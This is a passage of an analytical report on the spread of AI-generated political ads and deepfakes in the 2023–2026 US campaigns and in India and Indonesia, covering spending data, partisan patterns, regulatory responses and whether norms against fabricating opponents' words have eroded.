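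If Zaller's and Lenz's findings carry over, opinion should split by party, since Republicans have paid for most of the AI advertisements. The split was small in Jungherr and colleagues' second experiment, in June 2024. On the seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean stronger agreement that using AI is not how campaigns should act, Democrats averaged 5.65, independents 5.64 and Republicans 5.37.

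The gap between Republicans and other voters cannot have become very large by 2026, at least on fabricated videos. In the AAPC Foundation's poll, 90% of likely voters called such a video completely unacceptable. If Republicans made up 45% of the sample and every non-Republican gave that answer, about 78% of Republicans must have given it too. But the question named no party. Republicans may condemn the practice in general and still excuse it in their own candidate, as respondents did in the Jungherr experiments, so this poll can't show whether that excuse has spread.

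Views on regulation are similar across parties. In Georgia, where several Republicans used AI in their 2026 campaigns, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that two-thirds of Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The question was about AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking about jobs or children.

None of these polls measured what people thought other voters would condemn. Strategists who think the public has stopped caring may act on that belief even if 90% of voters still object.

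Consultants' opinions also matter, because they advise candidates on what they can get away with. The AAPC surveyed 200 current and former members in spring 2025 (AAPC Foundation, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*, 2025) and followed up with 213 in March 2026 (AAPC, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*, 2026). The public polls lack this kind of repetition, though samples of this size can only reveal changes of about ten points or more.

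FiftyPlusOne reports that in the 2026 survey, 20% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to produce an entire advertisement with AI without telling the public, compared with 11% of Democratic consultants and 6% of those who work for neither party. With disclosure, the figures were 68%, 56% and 41%. Disclosure therefore makes such advertisements acceptable to most consultants in both parties, although their own association's research suggests that it will lose their clients votes, or at least trust. Because the survey split only 213 people into three groups, the differences between Republican and Democratic consultants could be due to chance.

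## The United States, 2023 to 2026: the count of AI advertisements and the order of events

American campaigns bought more AI advertising than ever before, even as voters kept telling pollsters that fake videos of opponents were unacceptable. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, found less than $50,000 spent on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. By 11 October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections, it had found more than $137 million, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Republicans spent most of that money and Democrats mostly declined to copy them, so these elections are a fair test of how far one party's breach of a norm spreads.

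### Counting AI advertisements

The project's counts cover broadcast television, streaming and online advertising. In the table below, the May figures come from Wesleyan Media Project (2026), the September figures from Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the October figures from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

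| Count in 2026 | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | From Republican sponsors | With no AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 52% of ads |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 73% |

Nine days after the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final figure of $187 million. Deck took it from Loreben Tuquero at the Poynter Institute, the journalism school that owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and described it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. The figure is most likely Wesleyan's count updated through the election, since $187 million is 3,740 times $50,000.

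Spending grew about sevenfold in the 136 days from 28 May to 11 October, doubling about every seven weeks. The pace was steady. Spending doubled every 49 days over the summer, every 48 days from early September to 11 October, and every 51 days after that if $187 million was the total on election day.

But all political advertising grows as an election approaches. Spending on races for Congress and governor stood at just under $2 billion in late May. It was almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), and had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). AI advertisements therefore took about 1% of the money in May. Interpolating between the August and October totals gives roughly $6 billion for 11 October, which puts AI's share by then at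 about 2.3%. A share that rises from 1% to 2.3% in 136 days doubles about every sixteen weeks, less than half as fast as the raw spending. (If the October total covers more kinds of race than the May one, AI's share rose somewhat faster than this.)

Even sixteen weeks may overstate the pace, because the project changed how it searched. In May its researchers followed news reports and looked for AI disclaimers and obvious deepfakes, and their staff had only just begun reviewing the advertisements directly. By September the staff were also flagging advertisements with AI visuals, which the team then confirmed. Some of the 131 advertisements added to the list over the summer may already have been running in May. The same interpolation puts AI's share at about 2% in early September, so most of the rise from 1% to 2.3% came in the months when the search widened. From early September until October,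 spending on AI advertisements grew only a little faster than spending on all advertisements.

The number of AI advertisements counted is certainly too low, though the growth in that number may not be. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and researchers often cannot tell whether AI made a picture. The Texas Tribune (2026) judged one advertisement featuring the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt partly by its blurred signs, an oddly folded flag and the figure's unnatural movements, and it warned that detection software makes mistakes. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, said that his team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. The missing advertisements are therefore mostly those that would trouble voters least, and the count is probably more complete for fakes of opponents than for AI use in general.

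### What the totals include

Most of the 220 advertisements may not have broken any norm. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. Others used it to show their own candidate in fantasy scenes. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes two examples from California, in which Spencer Pratt, running for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor, became a gladiator in a packed arena.

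Advertisements about opponents range from jokes to something closer to forgery. Franz cited a spot from Maine in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. In Ohio, a Republican super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate) showed Sherrod Brown, a Democrat trying to return to the Senate, as a guest who will not leave a birthday party, stabbing at the leftover cake and pocketing a noisemaker (Shuham, 2026, *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*). The figure looks real and the scene never happened, though nobody would take it for news footage. An actor dressed as Brown could have made the same joke in 1996, but AI adds his likeness, so viewers may remember having seen Brown himself behave badly.

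The total of $137 million is thus a measure of adoption. It includes fakes of opponents without showing how many there were.

In the project's data, the share of advertisements with no AI notice rose from 52% in May to 73% in October, but the May figure was bound to be low because the team found some advertisements by searching for notices. The change from September to October is better evidence that disclosure fell. Multiplying the counts by the percentages gives about 51 labelled advertisements in September and 59 in October, so only about eight of the 56 added in those five weeks carried a notice. Heavily funded advertisements were also less likely to have one. In September, the 69% without a notice accounted for 78% of the spending.

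One would expect this if labels lose votes and campaigns can usually leave them off. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws, many of which exempt AI that deceives nobody. Both explanations could be true, and the count doesn't show whether a campaign was hiding a fake or saw no reason to label a harmless AI-generated image.

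### The party split

Republican sponsors paid for 81% of the advertisements in the October count and accounted for 88% of the spending on them. Democrats paid for 12% of the advertisements. Calculated from the percentages, the number of Republican advertisements rose from about 23 in May to about 178 in October, and Democratic ones from about 6 to about 26. Democratic use grew about half as fast as Republican use.

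Deck writes that 90% of the advertisements in the final count came from Republican-affiliated groups, but that figure probably refers to spending. To raise their share of advertisements from 81% to 90%, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more in three weeks while no one else released any. To raise their share of spending from 88% to 90%, they needed to account for about 95% of the last $50 million, which is much more plausible.

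Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and their supporters' reactions. He thinks Republicans moved sooner because leaders such as Trump have praised the AI industry, so Republican voters respond neutrally or favourably to AI advertisements. But Republican voters are only somewhat less wary of AI than Democratic voters. In polling that FiftyPlusOne collected, 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% mostly bad. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their area. That twelve-point gap seems too small to explain a ratio of nearly seven to one in advertisements. Party leaders' own use of AI probably mattered more.

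### Early fakes, 2023 and 2024

The Republican National Committee released the first well-known AI advertisement in April 2023, on the day Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign. It showed invented scenes from a second Biden term, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan, with a faint notice that AI had made the pictures. The scenes were predictions, and the video attributed no invented statements to Biden.

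Two months later the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, posted a video attacking Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination. The video mixed real photographs with pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the health official whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. The news agency AFP identified three of the pictures as AI fakes, which the campaign did not disclose in the post. People around DeSantis defended the video by pointing to fake pictures of DeSantis that Trump's side had posted. J. D. Vance, then a senator who supported Trump, called the images unacceptable.

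In July 2023 a super PAC backing DeSantis ran an advertisement in which an AI copy of Trump's voice read out one of his social media posts. Trump's campaign condemned the advertisement as an attempt to deceive the public. Two years later the Senate Republicans' committee defended its Schumer video by saying that the voice was fake but the words were real, which was also true of the 2023 advertisement.

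The 2023 episodes did not start a cascade. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls imitating Biden's voice, and within days the Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in such calls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). But AI did not define the campaign that followed. Ridout's explanation is that campaigns were cautious about ethics and their supporters' reactions, which would mean that a norm was holding them back. Tuquero, who covers AI and misinformation for PolitiFact, told Capital News Service (2026) that AI-generated content generally didn't look real enough at the time, which would mean that campaigns had little temptation to use it.

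The timing supports Tuquero. The fakes multiplied in the autumn of 2025, within weeks of the release of cheap and realistic video software. However, both parties had the same software, and only one used it heavily. Better tools explain when the fakes appeared, but the parties' different levels of caution are still needed to explain who made them.

### Autumn 2025

On 29 September 2025, as a government shutdown approached, Trump posted a fake video of Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives. The video, which had no label, used a copy of Schumer's voice to insult Schumer's own party and showed Jeffries in a sombrero and a false moustache. Jeffries called it racist. Vance, by then vice president, said it was funny and that the president was joking.

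Vance's two reactions are a small example of what Graham and Svolik measured among voters. He condemned a fake when it hurt his preferred candidate and laughed at one when his own side made it. The cases differ, since the sombrero made it obvious that the Trump video was a joke, while the Fauci pictures were meant to pass for photographs. But the video also had a realistic voice speaking invented words.

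The Donut (2026) describes an ad that showed Andrew Cuomo in jobs from subway conductor to stockbroker and attacked nobody. But later in October, his campaign for mayor as an independent posted an AI video in which criminals endorsed his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, and deleted it almost at once. His spokesman said staff had posted it by mistake.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee released its video of Schumer eighteen days after Trump's. The committee's video was more careful, with a notice and a real quotation, but two right-leaning publications still criticized it. That may be because a party committee's advertisement looked like a considered decision, while people had come to expect such things from Trump. FiftyPlusOne suggests that Trump's posts may have given other Republicans permission. The order of events is consistent with this, but the committee also had the new software,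 and none of its staff has said publicly that they took the idea from him.

The committee did not apologise. Mike Collins's fake video of Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, followed that autumn. In it, Ossoff says that he voted to keep the government shut and has seen farms only on Instagram, neither of which he had actually said. Collins's campaign defended the video as a new tactic for getting past unfriendly news coverage. The video's notice was barely legible. Within two months, Republicans had made one fake from a real quotation and two with invented speech.

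Trump withdrew one post after Republican senators, including Tim Scott of South Carolina, objected. It was a video he shared in February 2026 that included a clip of Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. The White House said a staff member had posted it, and Trump refused to apologise. The case fits Hobolt and Osnabrügge's finding that responses from a politician's own party count for more. But it concerned racism, and Americans' norm against racism is much older and stronger than any norm they have about synthetic video. Republicans did not object in the same way to the fake words in the September post.

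### The Talarico advertisements

James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator who ran for the Senate in Texas, became the most frequent target. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a lifelike fake of him reciting his own social media posts from years earlier. One post reads, "Radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country". According to The Express Tribune (2026), the words "AI-generated" appeared in easy-to-miss type in the lower right corner.

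The committee could again claim to be quoting its opponent, but this time the claim was only partly true. After that line an off-screen voice whispers "white men", and the fake Talarico answers "So true. So true." That reply could not have come from an old post. The committee invented the approving tone, which changed the message from something he once wrote to something he relishes today.

Talarico's campaign called the video one of several "stale attacks to mislead Texans", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad*. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, wrote that "These deepfakes are dangerous and wrong", according to a CNN report carried by KION (2026). Texas has banned deceptive election deepfakes since 2019, but the law covers only the thirty days before a vote.

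The next campaign against him came from outside the party, from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group aligned with Trump. In June, one of the six AI advertisements it made about Talarico showed him in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Millions of people watched it online, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). The group did not answer PolitiFact's questions. Egan and Stein (2026) report in The Bulwark, a news site critical of Trump, that the group was proud enough of the video to leak that it was spending six figures on it.

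In early September Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican nominee, posted an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon while delivering a made-up speech about God and gender. Talarico replied that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading", and said of Paxton's side, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." In January, while challenging Senator John Cornyn for the Republican nomination, Paxton had released an AI video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. Crockett's campaign criticised the video.

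| Date | Made by | Target | What the fake says |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Super PAC backing DeSantis | Trump | His own social media post |
| September 2025 | Trump | Schumer | Invented insults to his own party |
| October 2025 | Senate Republicans' committee | Schumer | A real quotation, repeated |
| Autumn 2025 | Collins's campaign | Ossoff | Invented remarks about the shutdown |
| March 2026 | Senate Republicans' committee | Talarico | Old posts, with an invented aside |
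| June 2026 | Citizens for Sanity | Talarico | A parody song |
| September 2026 | Paxton's campaign | Talarico | An invented speech |

The fakes did not become steadily more dishonest. Trump had already invented speech for Schumer before the committee made its more restrained version, and the June song deceived nobody about whether Talarico had sung it. The party committee stayed closer to real quotations than individual candidates did. This pattern reasonably fits what Chafetz and Pozen call the decomposition of a norm. By arguing that the words in its ad were real, the committee still acknowledged the rule against inventing an opponent's words, even as other Republicans broke it.

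AI advertising became common in the spring of 2026, about three years after the Republican National Committee's 2023 video. Of the 33 advertisements in Wesleyan's May count, 20 had first appeared since the beginning of April. The senatorial committee released its second fake of an opponent about five months after its first. By 16 June, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) was describing such advertisements as everywhere and as "warping the unspoken norms of political campaigns". The polls suggest that what campaigns did and what voters expected them to do had changed, but that what voters approved of had not.

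Republicans were quick to imitate the practice, and some used it against one another in primaries. In Kentucky, AI advertisements showed Representative Thomas Massie in an invented romance with two progressive congresswomen. In Georgia, they showed Republican candidates fighting each other and shovelling money into furnaces. The practice may spread most easily in primaries, because candidates of the same party often share consultants. Voters also cannot punish a fake by switching parties when both candidates belong to the same one.

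### Why Democrats mostly did not copy

In the competition model, a party answers a rival's fakes because holding back loses votes. After the Schumer video, Democrats had a year to respond, the same tools and, in some places, far more money. In the last two weeks of October, 93% of the advertising money in Georgia's Senate race favoured the Democrats. But Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) found in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, were not using AI in advertisements. By late October, a Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) described Democrats as shunning AI advertisements and using the Republican ones as evidence that the other party "doesn't care about the truth".

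Some of this restraint had little to do with decency, because a party whose staff dislike a tool will use it less for any purpose, good or bad. Axios reported that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and losing their jobs to AI, and were slower to adopt it for work that voters never see.

Other Democrats, such as Talarico with his "Made by humans, not AI" spot, treated restraint as a way to win votes. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* advised Democrats to answer fakes with plenty of footage of the real candidate, and cited Talarico's town halls as an example. The advice suits a candidate with a large social media team. A candidate few voters have seen is easier to misrepresent and has less footage to reply with.

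Democrats also wanted to require disclosure if they won control of Congress. If they had answered with their own fakes, they would have given up both the argument for that law and the contrast with Republicans. As with tax returns, Democrats lost little by keeping to the norm and could attack the other side for breaking it. Their voters also dislike AI somewhat more than Republican voters do, which raises the cost c of using it for a Democratic campaign and lowers it for a Republican one. The competition model allows c to differ between the two sides.

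Democrats imitated some of what Trump did. In 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, began mocking Trump with AI pictures and posts in capital letters, and said he was following the president's example. His remark is the clearest admission of copying in the American record. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video released by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman running for governor, in which he fights Trump in a boxing ring. But Newsom copied obvious ridicule, which Daepp and colleagues would class as a roast. Democrats mostly left realistic fakes, in which an opponent appears to say something he didn't, to Republicans.

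The American case is therefore evidence against the idea that one party's breach is enough to make the other follow, at least within a year. It is weaker evidence that the norm is secure among Democrats. Their restraint in 2026 coincided with their interests, since AI was unpopular and Republicans championed it. They could abandon the norm if those interests change, as Obama abandoned public financing when he could raise more money without it.

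### Whether the fakes won votes

Hilton and Pratt, the two California candidates whose AI advertisements showed them as heroes, both failed to win office, Pratt in a race for mayor. Amos, who asked three weeks after the election whether the spending had been effective, calls Hilton's a failed candidacy. Cuomo also lost in New York. These advertisements flattered the candidates who made them, so they provide little evidence about fakes of opponents.

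The attackers' record looks better when judged by how the targets of AI attacks fared. Massie lost his primary on 19 May, and Cornyn lost his runoff to Paxton a week later. But Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, had Trump's endorsement, and the two sides and their allies spent $33 million on advertising in one congressional district. The Texas Senate primaries cost more than $164 million. Nobody can tell from the results how much any one AI video contributed.

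If a typical advertisement moves vote choice by less than a point, as Coppock reports, the extra effect of making it with AI must usually be a fraction of that. A good poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, several times larger than the effect it would need to detect.

Comparing many races with and without AI advertisements could make small effects easier to detect, but other differences between the races would distort the results. Candidates tend to attack when they are behind, so campaigns that use fakes will lose more often than average even if the fakes help them. Republicans bought most of the AI advertising, so the comparison would also pick up everything else that helped or hurt them in 2026, including the president's popularity and the cost of living. Unequal spending would also affect the results. In Texas, according to Wesleyan, only 27% of advertising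 spending in the first half of October favoured Talarico, so the gap between him and Paxton on election day would reflect that imbalance as well as the Bible video and what voters already thought of both men.

A campaign could get better evidence from an experiment. It could make two attack advertisements from the same real quotation, one with the words printed over a photograph and the other with a fake of the opponent speaking them, and run each in randomly chosen television markets. Campaigns that have run such tests have little reason to publish them, since a positive result would help their rivals and a negative one would embarrass the consultants who recommended the technique.

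Votes also don't capture all of the damage. Ridout warned that candidates may spend their time rebutting fakes instead of explaining their plans, and that voters may give up on believing anything. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also fear people will begin to doubt genuine footage. That loss of trust would hurt every campaign, including those that never made a fake.

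Strategists will plan for 2028 without waiting for better evidence. Some may conclude that voters tolerate fakes because a campaign that used them won, as Bursztyn and colleagues' work would predict, while others may blame a loss on a backlash, even though the fakes probably moved too few votes to decide most races.

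## India and Indonesia: parties that adopted synthetic media early

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that has led India's national government since 2014, used AI-altered video in a Delhi campaign in February 2020, three years before the Republican National Committee released its first AI advertisement. The BJP disowned the technique within three days of the news coming out. Parties in India and Indonesia used synthetic media in their 2024 elections, mostly to promote their own leaders, and Indian parties have since used it against opponents. Few people in either country had needed to decide whether synthetic video was fair in politics before parties began using it, so there may have been no norm to erode.

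### The Manoj Tiwari videos

On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi elected its state assembly, WhatsApp users received two altered videos of Manoj Tiwari, the BJP's leader in the city, attacking the chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal. Tiwari appeared to speak English in one and Haryanvi, a dialect of a neighbouring state, in the other. A political communications firm working for the BJP had made both from an older clip in which he defended a citizenship law.

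VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election Campaign* (2020) broke the story on 18 February. Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the Delhi BJP's social media, told its reporter that the technology had "helped us scale campaign efforts like never before". On 21 February he called the party a "victim of this technology" and condemned its use, according to ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried*. Chowdhury (2020), in *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond*, attributes the reversal to angry reactions over the ethics of the videos.

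Bakshi backed away from a fake of his own party's leader as soon as people objected, which suggests that some norm already existed. But the other parties' answers to ThePrint show little agreement on what was wrong with the fake. The Aam Aadmi Party, Kejriwal's party, said it had no plans to use deepfakes but might consider them if there were "an absolute need". The head of social media for Congress, the main national opposition party, doubted they would work, because voters would sense the fabrication. Only a leader of Janata Dal (United), a party based in Bihar, objected to disinformation itself.

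The Election Commission of India had no position. Its spokesperson told Chowdhury, "There is no such issue in my knowledge."

MIT's web page on the case repeats a claim that the videos reached 15 million people in 5,800 WhatsApp groups. WhatsApp limited groups to 256 members at the time, so 5,800 groups could have held at most about 1.5 million people. The claim could be right only if members forwarded the videos very widely. Kejriwal won the election, so rival parties had no success to copy.

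### Authorised clones in 2024

Indian parties took four years to make synthetic media routine. They spent $50 million on authorised AI content for the national election of April to June 2024, according to New Lines Magazine. The journalist Nilesh Christopher told Daepp and colleagues that politicians were using deepfakes only for voter outreach and political memes.

Suppliers set some of the limits. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, told the same researchers that he stopped making such videos after a fake of the film actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal. He did not want the political clients who began to approach him. He and other technologists later published a pledge to be open about their use of AI, and he put a visible watermark on his work. Several founders of AI start-ups said they had turned down "unethical" requests because they feared legal consequences.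 A political consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, made one politician's picture cartoonish so that nobody would take it for real, and found that it conveyed the message just as well.

In February 2024, fifteen organisations and more than 200 individuals asked India's parties to promise publicly not to make deceptive synthetic media. No party made the promise, according to Waghre's *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (2026).

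Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave contradictory cues. In November 2023 he warned against deepfakes after seeing a video of a lookalike dancing, which he took for a fake of himself. In May 2024 he called a synthetic video of himself dancing a "delight" and praised its creativity. Police in Kolkata had just threatened people who shared a similar video of Mamata Banerjee, the opposition leader then governing West Bengal, so his good humour made her side look touchy. On Zaller's account, followers would have learned from this that joke fakes are harmless and that people who complain about them are bad sports.

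The use of AI to recreate dead leaders shows how one use of synthetic media can lead to another that its first users would object to. The Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), which then governed Tamil Nadu, had an AI-generated Karunanidhi speak at several events, and AI recreations of his late rival J. Jayalalithaa also appeared. In 2026 a synthetic video of C. N. Annadurai, who founded the DMK and died in 1969, circulated in support of a two-year-old party that was trying to unseat it. Because the DMK had used Karunanidhi's likeness in the same way, it had little basis for arguing that nobody may speak for the dead.

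### How much of it voters saw

Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* is one of the few studies to measure AI-made content as a share of a known total. About 400 people in three villages in northern and central India donated data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. Garimella hand-coded over 2,000 items that WhatsApp had flagged as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or less than 0.6%, were AI-made.

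Even those were not all political, and included pictures of an imaginary railway station in Ayodhya, muscular Hindu gods, memes against the opposition, soft pornography and inspirational clips.

The villagers were volunteers, and the data predate the 2024 campaign by half a year. Garimella found no AI-written text, possibly because nobody can reliably recognise it. The method would also miss much of what campaigns were buying, because a phone call in a candidate's cloned voice goes to one voter and never becomes a viral message. For synthetic pictures and videos that spread widely, though, the result agrees with later evidence. In an interview with Context, Garimella put the AI-made share during the 2024 election at about 1%, and Context reported that most of the fakes in that campaign were made without AI. According to Waghre, the fact-checkers Alt News and BOOM also found that AI accounted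 for little of the false material they debunked.

Garimella's explanation is that the BJP already had a vast network of WhatsApp groups and plenty of people to write for it. Cheaper content production does little for a party whose strength is distribution, and might help newcomers more.

Counts from 2026 are larger, but they come from searches for AI content, so they don't show what share of campaign material it made up. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* used keyword searches and found at least 19 AI videos about four state elections between January and April. DAHRD, a diaspora rights group based in the Netherlands, classified 432 Facebook and Instagram posts from the campaign in Assam, a state in the north-east, as probably AI-made, with 45.4 million views in total. These counts do show that AI content was no longer rare on official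 accounts.

### From promotion to attack

The Tiwari videos attacked Kejriwal, so Indian deepfakes carried hostile messages from the start. The parties later changed whose face or voice they faked.

The BJP's official account published four posts within six minutes around 11 p.m. on the night before the state of Maharashtra voted in November 2024, leaving almost no time for a rebuttal before the polls opened. The posts contained what the party said were leaked conversations implicating several people in a scam, including a member of a rival party. The fact-checkers BOOM and Logically Facts judged at least three of the clips to be AI-generated. If they were right, this is the clearest early case of an Indian party using its own account to publish fakes of its opponents without disclosing them. It came five months after a national election in which parties had mostly cloned their own politicians.

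In September 2025 both of India's main parties published hostile AI videos. The Bihar unit of Congress showed Modi's late mother scolding him in a dream over his conduct in politics, and the Patna High Court ordered the video's removal. On 15 September the BJP's Assam unit posted a 36-second video suggesting that Muslims would overrun the state if the party lost power. It ended with the words "90% Muslim population", according to Scroll's *Congress accuses Assam BJP of ‘spreading venom’ through AI-generated video*. Congress complained to the police. A former judge and a journalist petitioned the Supreme Court, which on 7 October told the BJP and X to respond, Alt News reported.

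Neither video would have fooled many people. The Assam one showed an imagined future, much as the Republican National Committee's 2023 video of a second Biden term did. The Assam video broke the norm against turning religious communities against each other, which is far older than AI and appears in the Model Code of Conduct, the Commission's rules for parties during elections. The BJP had already breached that norm in 2024 with ordinary animation, and Waghre found no evidence that the Commission acted then either. AI made it cheaper to produce such videos every week, but they don't show the collapse of a norm about AI.

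Some of the 2026 material was closer to deception. DAHRD counted 31 deepfakes that presented Gaurav Gogoi, the Congress leader in Assam, as a foreign agent, and reported that official party and ministerial accounts helped spread them. Other clips simply mocked politicians, including one from the BJP's official Assam account that showed Gogoi and the national Congress leader Rahul Gandhi laughing and then running away from a crowd.

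AI use also spread across parties in Kerala, where the campaign teams of the Left, Congress and the BJP's alliance were all making AI videos by March, according to Rediff's *AI enters Kerala poll arena, reshaping campaigns and voter perception* (2026). The article describes a convincing video of a BJP candidate, P. R. Sivasankar, leading a large procession. A fake crowd like this misinforms voters about how popular the candidate is.

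### The Commission's three advisories

The Election Commission responded by issuing instructions to parties, each more specific than the last. Waghre describes what happened after the first two, and The Quint covers what happened after the third.

| Advisory | What it told parties | What parties did next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Do not post deepfakes that break existing rules, and remove them within three hours of notice | The BJP posted the Maharashtra clips six months later, and they were still online in January 2026 |
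| January 2025 | Label synthetic campaign material | BJP units in Assam and Delhi repeatedly posted AI attacks on Muslims and Congress leaders, few of them labelled |
| October 2025 | Cover at least 10% of the visible area with the label, name the maker, keep records, and use nobody's likeness without consent | None of the 19 videos carried a label, and several came from official BJP, Congress and DMK accounts |

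The first advisory never explained who had to give notice or how. Taken literally, the October rule on consent would forbid nearly every fake of an opponent, and perhaps AI recreations of dead leaders too. It specified the size of the label but set no penalty for leaving it off.

National rules that took effect in February 2026 required platforms to label synthetic content and to remove unlawful posts within three hours of an official order. In April the Commission said it had acted on more than 11,000 posts since announcing the elections, according to the state broadcaster, News On AIR (2026). The Commission did not break down the total, so outsiders cannot tell how many posts were AI-made or came from parties. Waghre doubts that the Commission has the capacity or the will to restrain parties, and notes that opposition parties accuse it of favouring the BJP.

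Courts and police have imposed most of the visible penalties. Police in Kerala opened a case against X and one of its users over an AI video about Modi and the Election Commission (OECD's *Kerala Police Investigate AI-Generated Defamatory Video Targeting PM and Election Commission* (2026)). In November 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of AI videos and images of Rekha Gupta, the city's BJP chief minister, and held that satire may not inflict an "irreparable wound" on a person's dignity (Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026)). These two interventions and the Patna order all protected the BJP or its leaders, but three cases can't establish bias, and police in Kolkata had acted for an opposition leader. In Assam, by contrast, platforms took nothing down, and a court hearing took place twelve days after polling, according to DAHRD's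 findings in The Federal's *Use of artificial intelligence in Assam election campaign*.

Public anger did once force a removal. In February 2026 the BJP's Assam unit posted an AI video of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at framed photographs of men in skullcaps, then deleted it after criticism from the public and opposition parties. The deletion may have been tactical. Referring to wording that had left out the term "Bangladeshi", Sarma said publicly the next month that "we will correct it and post it again", treating the problem as one of legal drafting.

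### Indonesia's 2024 election

Suharto ruled Indonesia for three decades until 1998 and died in 2008. Golkar had been his political machine. In January 2024 Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the party, posted a deepfake on X in which Suharto urged Indonesians to vote for Golkar's candidates. Millions watched it. Aksa did not hide that it was AI, so critics objected mainly to what Suharto stood for. Many Indonesians remember him as a dictator whose forces killed and jailed opponents, but the video presented him as a kindly elder.

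A similar softening helped Prabowo Subianto, the presidential candidate Golkar backed. The army had discharged him in 1998 over the kidnapping of democracy activists, and he had lost the 2014 and 2019 presidential elections. In 2024 his campaign covered billboards and social media with a smiling, chubby-cheeked AI-made cartoon of him. Daepp and colleagues would class the cartoon as obvious and promotional. On 14 February he won 58.6% of the vote in a three-way race.

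Prabowo's 34-point lead over the runner-up was far too large for advertising to explain, and his other advantages explain it better than the cartoon does. His running mate was Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the son of Joko Widodo, the popular outgoing president who had beaten Prabowo twice. Prabowo had also been defence minister since 2019, and he led most polls before official campaigning opened in late November 2023. His cute image came partly from his dancing at rallies, which a cartoonist could have drawn without AI. The cartoon may have helped him with young voters who don't remember 1998, but no experiment separated its effect from everything else.

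### The court's ruling on candidate photographs

In November 2023 a lawyer, Gugum Ridho Putra, prepared a challenge to Indonesia's election law. He mainly objected that nothing stopped presidents and ministers from campaigning for relatives, but also that candidates could retouch their pictures without limit. The Constitutional Court first heard the case on 21 December 2023 and ruled on 2 January 2025, more than ten months after the election.

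Indonesia's Constitutional Court rejected the petitioner's complaint about relatives, which concerned something far more likely than a cartoon to have moved votes in 2024. It agreed in part with his complaint about pictures. Candidates must now use photographs of themselves that are "original and up-to-date" and not "excessively" manipulated with AI, according to the court's *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025). The judges reasoned that misleading pictures damage voters' ability to make an informed choice. An expert told the news agency Antara that the ruling mattered because people with little commitment to politics tend to choose by a candidate's face.

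In 2019, the same court dismissed a losing candidate's complaint that a rival for the upper house had excessively retouched her own photograph. The new ruling therefore created a standard for a practice the court had previously tolerated.

The rule covers only pictures that candidates use of themselves, so it would not apply to the Suharto video or a fake of an opponent. A strict reading might prohibit Prabowo's cartoon, even though it misled nobody about what he looks like. There is no agreed measure of "excessively". No national campaign has tested the rule yet, because the next presidential and parliamentary elections are in 2029.

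### Whether there was a norm to erode

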